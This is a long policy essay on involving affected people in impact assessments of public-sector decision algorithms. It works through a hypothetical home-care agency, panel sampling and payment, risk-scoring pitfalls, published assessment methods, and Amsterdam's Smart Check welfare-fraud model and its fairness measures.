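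Organisations "have their own agenda and priorities", as one researcher told Kim and colleagues. A charity that sells home care to the agency may not want to criticise it, and a dementia charity may know little about applicants with spinal injuries. All five researchers interviewed relied on personal contacts to find partners, and one pointed out that this leads back to the same people with the same interests. But approaching strangers is slow, and one interviewee's colleague e-mailed dozens of local non-profits without getting a single collaboration.

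The organisations can also replace the people they are supposed to represent. Allegheny County said it had sought "input from the community" on the risk score its child-protection screeners use. According to Pandey and Saxena, the outside stakeholders named in the county's process evaluation were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the official documents they examined lists families scored by the tool among the participants.

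Random selection gives the deployer less influence over who comes, but the makeup of the group still depends on who accepts. In Lin and colleagues' survey, 19.6% of the people invited completed a questionnaire that took about 12 minutes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) got answers from 62%, but it invited members of a panel who had already agreed to take surveys. Far fewer people will agree to attend several meetings. If 5% do, the agency has to invite 300 applicants to fill 15 seats, and the most seriously ill will mostly be among the 285 who don't take part.

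In an open call, the deployer hears from whoever has the time and confidence to respond. Gilman notes that people who come to public hearings tend to be better off, while those with several jobs or small children stay away. An open call is still a useful supplement because it can reach people who are not on any list.

The agency will reach very few people if it asks for those "affected by the algorithm". Only 8% of Lin and colleagues' respondents said they knew of an algorithm that their local government used to make or help make decisions. This understates their awareness, since 66% recognised at least one tool from a list, but the best known was smart traffic lights. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of 3,513 people in the UK, 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, compared with 93% for driverless cars. The agency should therefore invite people by the decision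 they have experienced, with a question such as "Have you applied for help at home, or thought about it?"

### What a panel of 15 can represent

Suppose the agency draws 15 applicants at random and all of them accept. If a group makes up a share *p* of applicants, the probability that the panel includes at least one of its members is

*1 − (1 − p)¹⁵*

| Group's share of applicants | Average number on the panel | Chance of at least one | Panel size needed for a 95% chance |
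|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 79% | 29 |
| 2% | 0.3 | 26% | 149 |

If panels of 15 were drawn at random from all applicants, about one in five would include nobody from a minority that makes up 10% of applicants, even though this group may suffer far more than its share of wrong refusals. If its members accepted invitations half as often as other applicants, the chance of including at least one would fall from 79% to 56%. A group that makes up 2% of applicants, such as those who are deaf and live alone, would usually have nobody on the panel.

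The same calculation shows why the panel should be drawn from applicants rather than the general population. Nesta, a British innovation charity, asks members of the public to assess AI tools for public services, which can show what taxpayers would accept. But if 2% of residents have applied for home care, about three out of four randomly chosen panels of 15 residents would include no applicants.

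Quotas prevent groups from being left out. The agency could reserve three seats for the minority, four for people it refused and three for carers, and some participants would count towards more than one quota. The panel would then no longer mirror all applicants, so it could be used to find faults but not to judge how common they are. A survey can correct for deliberate oversampling by weighting the answers, but objections raised in a panel discussion cannot be weighted in this way.

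With 15 seats, the agency will also have too few to give every group one, and a single reserved seat achieves little. Suppose 30% of deaf applicants have had trouble because the assessor phoned them. One deaf member chosen at random has a 30% chance of having had this trouble, while a separate meeting of ten deaf applicants, also chosen at random, has a 97% chance of including at least one person who has. The one member may also disagree with most deaf applicants about how serious the problem is, and nobody else in the room could tell.

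A separate meeting also spares people from having to explain themselves to a majority who have never had the problem. For questions about frequency, such as how many refused applicants have fallen since the refusal, the agency needs a larger sample, perhaps a telephone survey of 150 people. Averages in such a survey can hide large differences between groups. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 39% of the public were concerned about police facial recognition, but 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents were. The institute could detect this because it had oversampled these groups, along with people on low incomes and people with few digital skills.

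According to Gilman, small, intensive processes tend to influence decisions more but exclude more people, so experts advise combining methods and making representatives answerable to the groups they come from. The agency could set up a panel of 15 with quotas, hold separate meetings for the two or three groups most at risk, and run a survey to check whether the panel's worries are widespread. A small town that can afford only one of these should probably hold the meetings with people it has refused, because they know most about the most serious errors.

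### Payment, support and protection

Inviting people achieves little if they cannot take part. *PACE*, by Hassan, Asad and colleagues, lists five obstacles to participation in public-sector AI: people don't know about the systems, can't see how decisions are made, lack technical skills, become involved too late, or find that the meetings and materials don't suit their abilities.

Payment is the first thing to settle, because everyone else in the meetings is there on a salary. If 15 people attend six three-hour meetings and read for two hours before each, they work 450 hours, or about 6% of what the agency's five caseworkers work in a year. A fee can harm participants if a benefits office counts it as income, so the agency should check this before it pays anyone. Organisations need money too, and one of Kim and colleagues' interviewees stressed that they must be able to pay their staff for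 coordinating.

Gilman recommends accessible places, hours that suit working people, help with transport, food and childcare, and interpreters where necessary. People who need home care may also need a visit at home or a late start, because getting dressed can take them until eleven. A daughter who cares for her mother needs someone to take over while she attends. Online meetings save travel but exclude people who cannot get online, so the agency should also let people take part by telephone.

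Documents should be short and concrete. Participants will find it easier to respond to "If you can walk to the shop on a good day, you will probably get less help" than to "The model assigns a lower weight to intermittent mobility limitations". They also need an independent adviser who can check the agency's claims, for example by asking how the 5% error rate breaks down by group. Gilman cites studies of environmental programmes in which giving affected people technical advisers led to better decisions and greater public confidence. The agency should pay for the adviser, but the participants should choose them, as workers' representatives can choose their own expert under the EU's Platform Work Directive.

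People will not answer candidly if they fear for their care. Kersing's *The Digital Welfare State*, a 2026 study of Rotterdam's benefits service, found that recipients felt treated like a "thief or toddler". They responded to the city's demands for data by pleasing officials, fighting them, withdrawing or getting others to help. Kersing did not study participation panels, but the same behaviour would distort them, because people who try to please officials would praise the system and those who withdraw would not attend.

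Participants may lose care because of something they say. For example, a participant might mention that her neighbour cooks for her on Sundays, a caseworker might hear it, and she might lose two hours of care at her next assessment. The agency should have an outside organisation recruit the participants and keep their names, and should promise in writing that nothing they say will enter their files. It could also ask that organisation to check a year later whether participants lost care more often than similar applicants, although with 15 people only a large difference would show. Anonymity is weakest for small groups, since everyone will know who the only deaf participant was. An organisation that represents such a group may have to pass on what its members say.

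### When participation is staged

A deployer can do all of this and still use the participants mainly to win approval for a system it has already chosen. *The Right to AI* (2025) calls it "participation-washing" when people are invited "without real decision-making power or follow-through". *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many user surveys and one-off consultations in the "tokenistic middle" of Arnstein's ladder, a 1969 ranking of participation by how much power it gives people.

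Agencies can stage participation without acting in bad faith. Pandey and Saxena analysed 22 documents about three American cases and argue that the way agencies record participation filters out the most inconvenient contributions. An agency can easily count meetings and sort comments into themes, but it has no category for the objection that the system should not exist. Allegheny County recorded a discussion about whether its tool would collect new data on families. Research with affected families had found a deeper objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of maltreatment, but Pandey and Saxena found no official document showing that the county had considered and rejected it.

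The Detroit case is less clear. The police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or approval by the city council. At a council meeting in 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty objected that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council renewed the contract anyway, and one member explained that victims of crime want every available tool. Consulting people three years after the first contract looks bad, but the renewal alone does not show that the hearing was staged, because the elected councillors may have understood the objection and disagreed with it.

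Pandey and Saxena's theory is also hard to refute. In Oakland, the council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena count this rule as a partial escape from the problem, and they count the city's later failure to hand over documents as the same problem in another place. The Allegheny evidence is stronger because anyone can compare the list of participants with the list of people the tool scores.

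Outsiders can look for similar signs elsewhere. One is a contract signed before the first meeting. This seems common, since *Participatory AI* (2025) cites research which found that most participation comes after developers have made the core design decisions. Other signs are minutes that record how many people attended but not what they said, and an agenda that doesn't include the option of stopping the project.

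The most useful check is to compare the plans from before and after participation. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) mentions Boston, which documented the changes it made to project plans because of public input. The reasons for changing a plan or leaving it alone also matter, because a cynical deployer could put a bad feature in the first draft to remove it later, and an unchanged plan may have been good already. ECNL, writing about AI tools for public consultations, advises organisers to tell participants which suggestions they adopted, which they discarded and why.

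Modest consultation can improve a system, as when Amsterdam dropped age from its model, but that doesn't show that participants approved of the system. Critics mostly object to deployers that never seriously considered stopping, so defenders don't answer them by saying that a deployer that had to obey every objection would never build anything. Both sides face a more awkward problem, because Saxena and colleagues find only limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI at all. They suggest writing participation into vendor contracts so that it starts before the design is fixed, though a vendor could treat this requirement as just another workshop to hold and bill for.

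An affected group that suspects the consultation is staged faces risks whether or not it takes part. If it stays away, the agency loses the group's knowledge and may go ahead regardless. If it joins, the agency may use its name in a press release. The group can make this less likely by setting written conditions beforehand: the agency will publish the group's objections in the group's own words, will not describe attendance as support, and will accept that members may leave and say publicly why.

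## Running the risk assessment with affected people

If the home-care agency accepts such conditions and fills its panel of 15, the agency and the panel can carry out an impact assessment together.

Participants can change much less if the assessment starts late. ECNL recommends doing it at the design stage, before development begins, and getting senior managers to accept beforehand that the findings may lead them to change the system fundamentally or stop work on it. An agency that consults people after it has fixed the design usually asks them about details such as how to word the refusal letter, not about who should get one.

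### Starting with the purpose

Participants should first discuss whether the agency needs the system at all. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a voluntary guide to assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, calls such a question a "zero question". A team should consider whether existing processes would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, whether the effects would be fair across groups, and whether it has the staff and money to deal with the risks.

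Suppose the agency wants the system because applicants wait nine weeks for a decision. The participants may know that five of those weeks are spent waiting for a doctor's letter, which the agency requests only after reading the form. A system that decided instantly would save at most four weeks. Asking for the letter on the first day might save almost as much and cost nothing.

HUDERIA places the zero questions in its first stage, before the team talks to affected people. Teams may change the order, but a team that follows the printed order will have decided that the system is worth having before hearing from anyone who applied for care. The agency should therefore ask the panel the zero questions at its first meeting.

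Some deployers exclude the question of whether to automate at all, for example by starting the agenda with "How can we make the system fair?" If elected politicians have already chosen automation, 15 applicants have no mandate to reverse that choice, and debating it could take up all six meetings. This justifies limiting the time for the debate, but not excluding it. The agency can record the objections and send them to whoever made the decision.

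Participants will probably raise the project's purpose anyway. Saxena and colleagues describe studies that helped community members discuss AI projects at an early stage by using visual prompts, including comicboarding, in which people respond to a project through comic strips. The participants questioned whether the problem, as the developers had framed it, mattered to society, and pointed out structural problems that the developers could not see.

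### Disclosure and participants' own accounts

The agency next explains what the system is for, what information it uses, how often it is wrong and what the alternatives are. "Of every 100 people the system would refuse, 15 should have received care" is more useful to an applicant than "The system is right 95% of the time." If the agency does not know an error rate, it should say so.

A full list of the system's inputs lets participants notice what is missing, such as falls at night. The assessment also needs error rates for the alternatives to the system. Without them, participants will compare the system with a perfect caseworker, or the agency will compare it with an imaginary bad one.

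Jargon can ruin this step without anyone complaining. If participants say little, or only ask what words mean, the agency should rewrite its documents before concluding that nobody has objections. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, participants spent three preparatory stages learning about the municipal system and the city's public register of algorithms before mapping the system together in the fourth. They were municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society organisations, so people who have never read a policy document will need at least as much preparation. The system's developers did not take part because the study was mainly about the register. The agency should have a developer at hand, since participants may ask questions only a developer can answer, such as "Why does it ask about stairs?"

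Before the panel discusses the system, each participant describes what happened when they applied for care, from the first phone call to the decision letter. The agency should collect these accounts one at a time, because in a group the second speaker tends to tell a story like the first one's. The accounts also give the agency a baseline of existing problems. If half the participants had trouble reaching anyone by telephone, the system did not cause this, but it will make the trouble worse if more people have to call to correct an automated decision.

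### Building harm scenarios

A harm scenario that just says "bias" is too vague to test. A useful one describes a person, what goes wrong, what happens as a result and why nobody corrects it in time. For example, a man with multiple sclerosis fills in the form on a good day, the system marks him for refusal, and a caseworker who reads the same form agrees. He can no longer get to the toilet in the morning, and he falls before anyone hears his appeal.

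*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) tested two structured ways to find scenarios, and both did clearly better than a blank board. In a Futures Wheel, a group writes the new system in the middle of a board and adds three rings of consequences by repeatedly asking what would happen next. For instance, a refusal might lead a daughter to cut her working hours and then to lose her job. In Empathy Mapping, the group picks a person the system affects and writes down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels.

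One weakness of Empathy Mapping is that a team imagines what someone feels when it could have asked them. The workshops had four to seven people each, because a few people tend to dominate larger groups. The agency's panel could likewise split into three groups of five.

### Who finds which harms

Govers and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI helps people find harms. They ran ten workshops with 54 participants, who discussed either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating donor kidneys. In half of the workshops, participants could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. For the chatbot, groups with AI listed 96 risks and groups without it listed 80. Outside raters judged the risks found with AI slightly more severe (3.56 versus 3.30 on a five-point scale). For the kidney system, the lists were similar in length (46 and 42 risks) and severity, but the risks found with AI were more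 specific to the system.

The AI mostly suggested risks about what the model could or could not do, while participants more often suggested societal and long-term risks. This evidence is thin because the ten workshops allow only one group for each combination of topic, method and AI use, so one lively group could account for much of any difference. Govers and colleagues also recruited participants from universities and companies rather than recruiting kidney patients.

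*Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), an older experiment, shows more clearly what language models can miss. Researchers had GPT-4 write ten scenarios for each of ten themes and compared them with harms that human authors had named. The labour scenarios were mostly about unemployment and largely left out lost revenue and changing job roles. Of the ten scenarios on legal rights, only three mentioned harms related to legal action, and none mentioned freedom of expression. Newer models may well do better, but no model has access to details that nobody has written down, such as the agency's phone line closing at noon.

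Lay people miss things too, especially when the system has never made a decision about them. *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) analysed what paid online workers wrote about 745 decision tools used by the US government. Removing poor answers left 2,560 explanations, about 3.4 per tool. Only 40% of the explanations raised a concern about privacy, bias or harmful results, but at least one worker raised such a concern about 76% of the tools. Several workers therefore find more concerns than one does, although the gain levelled off as the number of workers approached five.

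The workers were also rather optimistic. In 61% of the ratings, they disagreed that the tool could have negative effects on society. Some of the tools, such as those that measured air pollution or flood risk, were probably harmless. But people also find it easier to approve of a fraud detector when it has never stopped their benefits.

For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 American adults using 24 expert-checked scenarios about a fictional AI tool. Most respondents knew about failures visible in the tool's answers, such as invented facts, but many didn't know about problems that began earlier, such as how developers collected their data. If this carries over to home care, applicants will notice a letter that wrongly counts on a daughter's help, but not that the system learned from ten years of overly strict decisions.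 The independent adviser to the assessment's participants could raise the second problem.

Expert judgments are not a reliable standard for correcting everyone else's. A survey in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) found that lay people had different ethical concerns from those language technology professionals usually flag. In *Farsight* (2024), specialists in responsible AI agreed little with each other when they rated possible harms of AI applications, and the researchers call for methods that account for different views on severity and likelihood. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (2024) distinguishes domain experts from people whose expertise comes from experience, and leaves open how to settle disagreements between them.

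A deployer that collects complaints from the internet instead of holding meetings may miss harms to some groups. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a list of AI harms from comments on Reddit, whose users tend to be young, male, American and highly educated. The paper acknowledges that the list probably under-represents harms to older adults, women and people who do not speak English. This makes it a particularly poor sample for a home care agency.

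These studies support combining sources more than relying on any one group. None of them compared experts' assessments of a system with those of people it had actually made decisions about, so they do not show that affected people find more harms or worse ones. The better argument for asking affected people is that they know facts the others lack, such as who helps them out of bed.

The agency should let the panel finish its own list before showing anyone a list from experts or a language model. Most groups in Govers and colleagues' workshops preferred to work this way and turned to the AI when they got stuck. Some also turned to it when time was short, and one participant noticed that the group then became "less critical of what the tool said". The agency should therefore plan an extra hour for checking the AI's suggestions.

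### Rating the harms

Once the list is complete, the agency and the participants rate each scenario on severity, number of people affected, likelihood and reversibility. They should rate separately first and then compare.

Suppose the agency automates grants and has caseworkers decide the cases the system would refuse. The agency still wrongly refuses 42 people a year, 20 of whom already have care, have to reapply, and cannot get out of bed or eat without help. Automatic grants also delay payments to clients who receive money to pay a carer of their choice. The payments office cannot keep up, so 600 of these clients a year get their first payment three weeks late.

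The agency rates both harms from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst, and multiplies the scores:

| Rating | Late payments | Loss of essential care |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 | 5 |
| Number of people | 4 | 1 |
| Likelihood for an applicant | 4 | 1 |
| Difficulty of reversing the harm | 2 | 3 |
| Product | 64 | 15 |

Late payments score more than four times as high. If the agency deals only with harms that score above 50, it will overlook the 20 people who cannot get out of bed.

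One reason is that the agency has counted the number of people twice. Late payments affect 3% of the 20,000 applicants and loss of care affects 0.1%, so the likelihood for an applicant is just the number of people affected divided by 20,000. If likelihood meant the chance that the harm happens to anyone during the year, both harms would get a 5, and their products would be almost level at 80 and 75, although nothing had changed for anybody.

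Another reason is that the scores are only ranks. Multiplying them treats a severity of 5 as two and a half times as bad as a severity of 2, though nobody at the agency has claimed that it is. The agency could instead ask participants how many late payments would be as bad as one person losing essential care. With 600 late payments and 20 people losing care, loss of care does more total harm if the answer is above 30. Someone who has lain in bed until noon waiting for help would probably give a much higher number.

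Participants can also correct the ratings. The agency gave loss of care a 3 for reversibility because it can restart payments within a week of a successful appeal. A participant may point out that her carer had found another client by then, and that she took three months to find a new carer. Changing the 3 to a 5 raises the product from 15 to 25, which is still far below 64. Better information from participants therefore does not help much if the formula is bad. With the other meaning of likelihood, the product would rise to 125 and loss of care would rank first.

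They may also know how the two harms are connected. Suppose carers tell the agency that some of them quit because they cannot afford to work unpaid for three weeks. If 5% of late payments lead a carer to leave a client who depends on that help, another 30 people lose essential care, more than the 20 the agency had counted. Paying on time would then be one of the best ways to prevent the most severe harm.

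Averages can hide harm to a minority in the same way. Suppose 12 of the 20 people belong to a minority that makes up 10% of applicants. Then 0.6% of minority applicants lose essential care, compared with 0.04% of other applicants and 0.1% of applicants overall. The Council of Europe advises teams to consider each group's "level of exposure", meaning the proportion of the group that a system harms.

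Averaging the participants' scores can also make a serious harm look moderate. If the three minority members rate a scenario 5 and the other twelve rate it 2, the average is 2.6. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites evidence that demographic groups rate the same AI responses differently, and warns that a majority vote can erase minority views. ECNL calls a similar problem "statistical drowning", where AI tools that summarise public consultations put frequency before importance. The agency should therefore record the range of scores and ask the people who gave the highest and lowest scores for their reasons.

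HUDERIA allows teams to use calculations, matrices or rules rather than prescribing a formula, and suggests that they may consider grave effects on a few people as well as mild effects on many. The agency could follow a rule that every scenario with a severity of 5 gets a test or a safeguard, whatever its other scores, and use the number of people affected and the likelihood only to decide what to do first.

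Defenders of a single score can fairly object that such a rule favours vivid stories, and that an agency could spend its whole budget on disasters that never happen. To limit this risk, the agency can consider only scenarios for which someone has explained how the harm would come about and estimated roughly how often. A harm to twenty people a year would easily qualify. The agency can also still fix late payments, which may only take another clerk.

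### From scenarios to tests and written answers

The agency then turns every serious scenario into a test, a safeguard or both. Tests work for errors that the agency can reproduce before launch. It could take old cases of people who depended on essential care, run them through the system and the caseworkers' review, and count the wrong refusals.

Such a test needs many cases. Suppose 1,000 applicants a year depend on essential care and 20 of them, or 2%, are wrongly refused. If the agency tests 50 cases, it has a 36% chance of finding no wrong refusals. With 150 cases, the chance falls to about 5%. A small agency may not have 150 old cases for which the right decision is well established.

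A safeguard can protect people even if the agency doesn't know the exact error rate. In this case, the agency could continue existing care until a caseworker has visited the client and any appeal is over. This costs money, because some people who are found ineligible will keep their care for a few more weeks. It also doesn't help first-time applicants, who have no care to continue and would need another safeguard, such as a temporary carer during an appeal.

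A finished entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Loss of essential care |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A client reapplies. The form does not ask who helps her out of bed. The system marks her for refusal, the caseworker reads the same form and agrees, and her morning visits stop. |
| People harmed | About 20 a year, 12 of them from the minority, and perhaps 30 more whose carers leave after late payments |
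| Agency's rating | Severity 5, reversible within weeks |
| Participants' rating | Severity 5, about three months to find a new carer |
| Test | 150 old cases before launch, with results for the minority shown separately |
| Safeguards | A new question on the form, a visit before care stops, and care continues during an appeal |
| Disagreement | Four participants want a doctor to confirm every refusal. The agency declines because this would add three weeks. |
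| Responsible | Head of assessments, before the trial begins |

The entry records the disagreement because the four participants may turn out to be right. If the agency wrote only that "participants discussed medical confirmation", nobody could tell a year later that some of them had asked for it and the agency had refused. The record also needs a place for objections to the system as a whole, which Pandey and Saxena found missing from Allegheny County's official documents.

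Finally, the agency answers every point in writing, stating that it has changed something, will test something, has passed the point on, or has rejected it, with a reason. If the panel raises 60 points and each answer takes half an hour, one person can answer them all in 30 hours, less than a working week. ECNL recommends publishing the entire assessment, not just a summary. Because there are so few participants, the agency will have to remove details that could identify them, and should let them check the text before publication.

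### Four published methods

HUDERIA is the most detailed of the methods compared here, but it leaves the involvement of affected people optional. A team first analyses the risks from documents and its own knowledge. It then consults affected people "as appropriate" and uses what they say to correct its list of harms and plan safeguards. The Council of Europe also recommends that team members consider how their own background limits what they notice. This is sensible, but it is a poor substitute for inviting someone with experience of home care when no one on the team has needed it.

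Affected people do more under ECNL's method. It is meant for AI tools that analyse public consultations, but it covers the EU AI Act's fundamental rights assessment, and most of its steps would suit a benefits system. Representatives of affected communities join the assessment team before development begins. The team then holds focus groups in accessible places, pays the participants and tells them afterwards which of their input it used.

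In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute designed a method for England's health service to use when developers request medical images to train AI. The developers first write down the harms they foresee, then discuss the project with patients and members of the public at a workshop. They revise their assessment before a committee decides whether to give them the images. The timing is good because the developers still need the images from the health service. But the patients respond to a project that others have chosen, so they may have little chance to suggest a different one.

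On participation, Canada's questionnaire only asks the federal department whom it has consulted.

| Method | When affected people take part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | After the first risk analysis, if the team considers it appropriate | Correct and add to the harms and safeguards |
| ECNL | Before development | Sit on the assessment team, discuss benefits and harms, and learn what the team used |
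| Ada Lovelace Institute | Before developers get the data | Question the developers and discuss harms |
| Canada | When the department chooses, if at all | Whatever the department asks of them |

For the home-care agency, combining ECNL's timing with HUDERIA's zero questions seems best. HUDERIA's full process may be too much for a small deployer, but teams are meant to use only the parts they need.

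There is little evidence on how these methods work in practice. Leslie and Klymchuk's *From Treaty to Practice* describes a pilot of HUDERIA in Ukraine in 2024 and 2025. Companies applied it to products including video analytics, a fitness app, a tool for filling in doctors' reports, and assistive technology for people managing autism or recovering from trauma. Each company had a mentor with a legal focus. The companies asked for basic training in human rights. They also asked for more concrete examples of how severe a risk is for different groups, which people from those groups could have supplied.

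Leslie and Klymchuk consider the pilot a success, and in August 2025 Ukraine's digital ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its AI sandbox, a scheme for testing new products. But Leslie works at a university that helped develop HUDERIA, and Klymchuk advises the Ukrainian government. Their account gives no example of a harm that affected people identified or of a product that a company changed as a result.

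In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), classroom teams each filled in one of three published assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot, either a general chatbot or one that interviewed job applicants. The study concluded that such forms could help people imagine and reduce harms. The exercise involved no real applicants who could object, so it provides little evidence about what participation adds.

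The home-care agency could collect better evidence at little cost. Its staff, the panel and a language model would each write a list of harms before seeing the others' lists, and the agency would keep all three. A year after launch, it could check which harms had occurred and which lists had included them.

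## Deciding what force the participants' findings have

Four of the home-care agency's participants wanted a doctor to confirm every refusal, but the agency declined because this would add three weeks. It was free to do so because it had not agreed to follow the participants' findings. An agency should tell its panel in writing, before the first meeting, what will happen if they disagree, because people may want to know this before they give up six afternoons.

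### From advice to veto

| Force | What the agency must do about the doctor's confirmation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Consider it | The agency considers it for five minutes |
| Duty to give reasons | Accept it, or publish its reasons for refusing | Stock reasons, such as "not feasible at present" |
| Agreed conditions and stop rules | Launch only if certain tests succeed, and suspend the system if results cross an agreed limit | Limits so loose that nothing ever crosses them |
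| Joint decision | Reach agreement with the panel, or go to whoever settles deadlocks | The agency's salaried staff outlast the volunteers |
| Veto | Keep the system switched off until the panel consents | The panel blocks something that would help people outside the room |

An agency can mix these. It might treat most of the panel's points as advice, accept a stop rule for loss of essential care, and give the panel a veto over one item on the form.

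A duty to give written reasons takes little effort to meet, and it does more than one might expect because others can check the reasons. Suppose an agency refuses a change because a doctor's signature takes three weeks to get. If a participant rings three surgeries and learns that it takes four days, the agency can still refuse, but it has to find a better argument.

Participants' power in a joint decision depends on the voting rules. If officials have eight votes and participants seven, the participants are still only advising. German works councils have a stronger position because their right of co-determination prevents an employer from simply outvoting them on systems that monitor staff.

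### What Amsterdam's council could do

Amsterdam's Participation Council had the weakest of these powers. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the ordinance that set it up, let the council advise the city's executive at an early stage, whether or not the executive had asked. The executive had to expressly consider the advice but did not have to explain why it rejected it. The council had up to 15 members, and at least a third of the seats were for benefit recipients who spoke for themselves. The executive appointed the members, normally on the council's own nomination.

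When the city asked for advice, the council had four weeks to give it and could extend this once by another four, which is a short time for volunteers to assess a statistical model. The city disregarded late advice. But the executive also had to make sure that the benefits department did not treat recipients worse for sitting on the council, and this provision deserves copying.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. Until then, a caseworker read each welfare application and decided whether to send it to the investigators. Smart Check was meant to make this decision instead, flagging fewer people while finding more of the applications with serious errors. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city projected that it would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

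The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input changes the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Applicants who scored above 0.56 faced further scrutiny, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains.

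Officials presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and came back for two more meetings. The city changed some of the inputs in response, but the members remained opposed. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told reporters. The council asked the city to stop in a letter of March 2022, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with the project, which its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved.

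Officials have since described this rather mildly in openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, writing that the council "provided valuable input" and that the city eventually discontinued the algorithm. They leave out that the council had asked the city to do so 20 months earlier. The same guidelines tell officials to explain honestly what they did with residents' input.

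### Four ways to compare two groups

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

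These comparisons all use one measure of fairness, and Lighthouse Reports calculated three others for the same model:

| Measure | What it compares between groups | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
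| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, because flags against them were more often mistaken, but non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the other measures. Both defenders and critics of the model could therefore cite accurate numbers from the table to support their case.

The measures conflict because the two groups differed in how many people had something to investigate. The percentages imply that this was true of about 597 in every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 470 in every 1,000 Dutch ones. Suppose a new model catches 60% of these people in both groups, and a third of its flags are wrong in both groups. It seems perfectly even-handed:

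| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Something to investigate | 597 | 470 |
| Rightly flagged | 358 | 282 |
| Wrongly flagged | 179 | 141 |
| Nothing to investigate | 403 | 530 |
| False positive rate | 44% | 27% |

An honest non-Dutch applicant is still much more likely to be investigated than an honest Dutch one. The designers could reduce that risk by requiring stronger evidence before the model flags a non-Dutch applicant. But then a flag would mean something different for each group, and the model would probably catch a smaller share of the non-Dutch applications with errors.

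This is a mathematical limit, so more careful programming cannot remove it. If the groups differ in the share of people who have something to investigate, no useful but imperfect model can equalise the catch rate, the false positive rate and the false discovery rate all at once. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports seems to overstate the limit when it says that reducing one gap always widens another. In Amsterdam, however, the city's correction narrowed the gap in wrongful flags and widened the gap in the false discovery rate.

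The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The aim is reasonable, but the measure divides the number of applicants wrongly flagged by all applicants, including those with real errors. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of both groups, the city would have considered it fair. Yet of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 403 were honest, and 137 of those (34%) would have faced investigation, compared with 26% of honest Dutch applicants.

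All four measures also depend on labels from past investigators, who decided which applications had deserved investigation. The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators found fault more readily with migrants, the difference between 597 and 470 partly reflects the investigators' attitudes.

Statisticians can work out how each measure would affect each group, but they have no special authority to choose between the measures. An honest applicant may care most about her own risk of investigation, which the false positive rate describes. Someone who has already been flagged may care more about whether the flag means the same for him as for his neighbour. The people who would bear the mistakes should therefore have a large say in the choice. They can discuss, without knowing the formulas, whether it is acceptable that 44 of every 100 honest migrants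 face an investigation, compared with 26 of every 100 honest Dutch people.

Participants should also help choose which groups to compare. Amsterdam corrected its model for nationality only. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants, and the city told reporters that it had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women. A dozen characteristics produce thousands of such combinations, and no pilot is large enough to test them all, so somebody has to decide which matter most.

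None of these measures limits the total number of mistakes, so a model that wrongly investigated 40% of every group could pass as fair. Van der Vliet had asked a simpler question about Smart Check: "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

### The pilot and its end

The city corrected the first model by reweighting its training data. Among past applications with real errors, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. Among applications without errors, it did the reverse. The model therefore learned a weaker link between errors and whatever distinguished non-Western applicants. It then wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth checking.

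In the 2023 pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 real applications, Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer. It was also no better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, so the bias had returned in the opposite direction.

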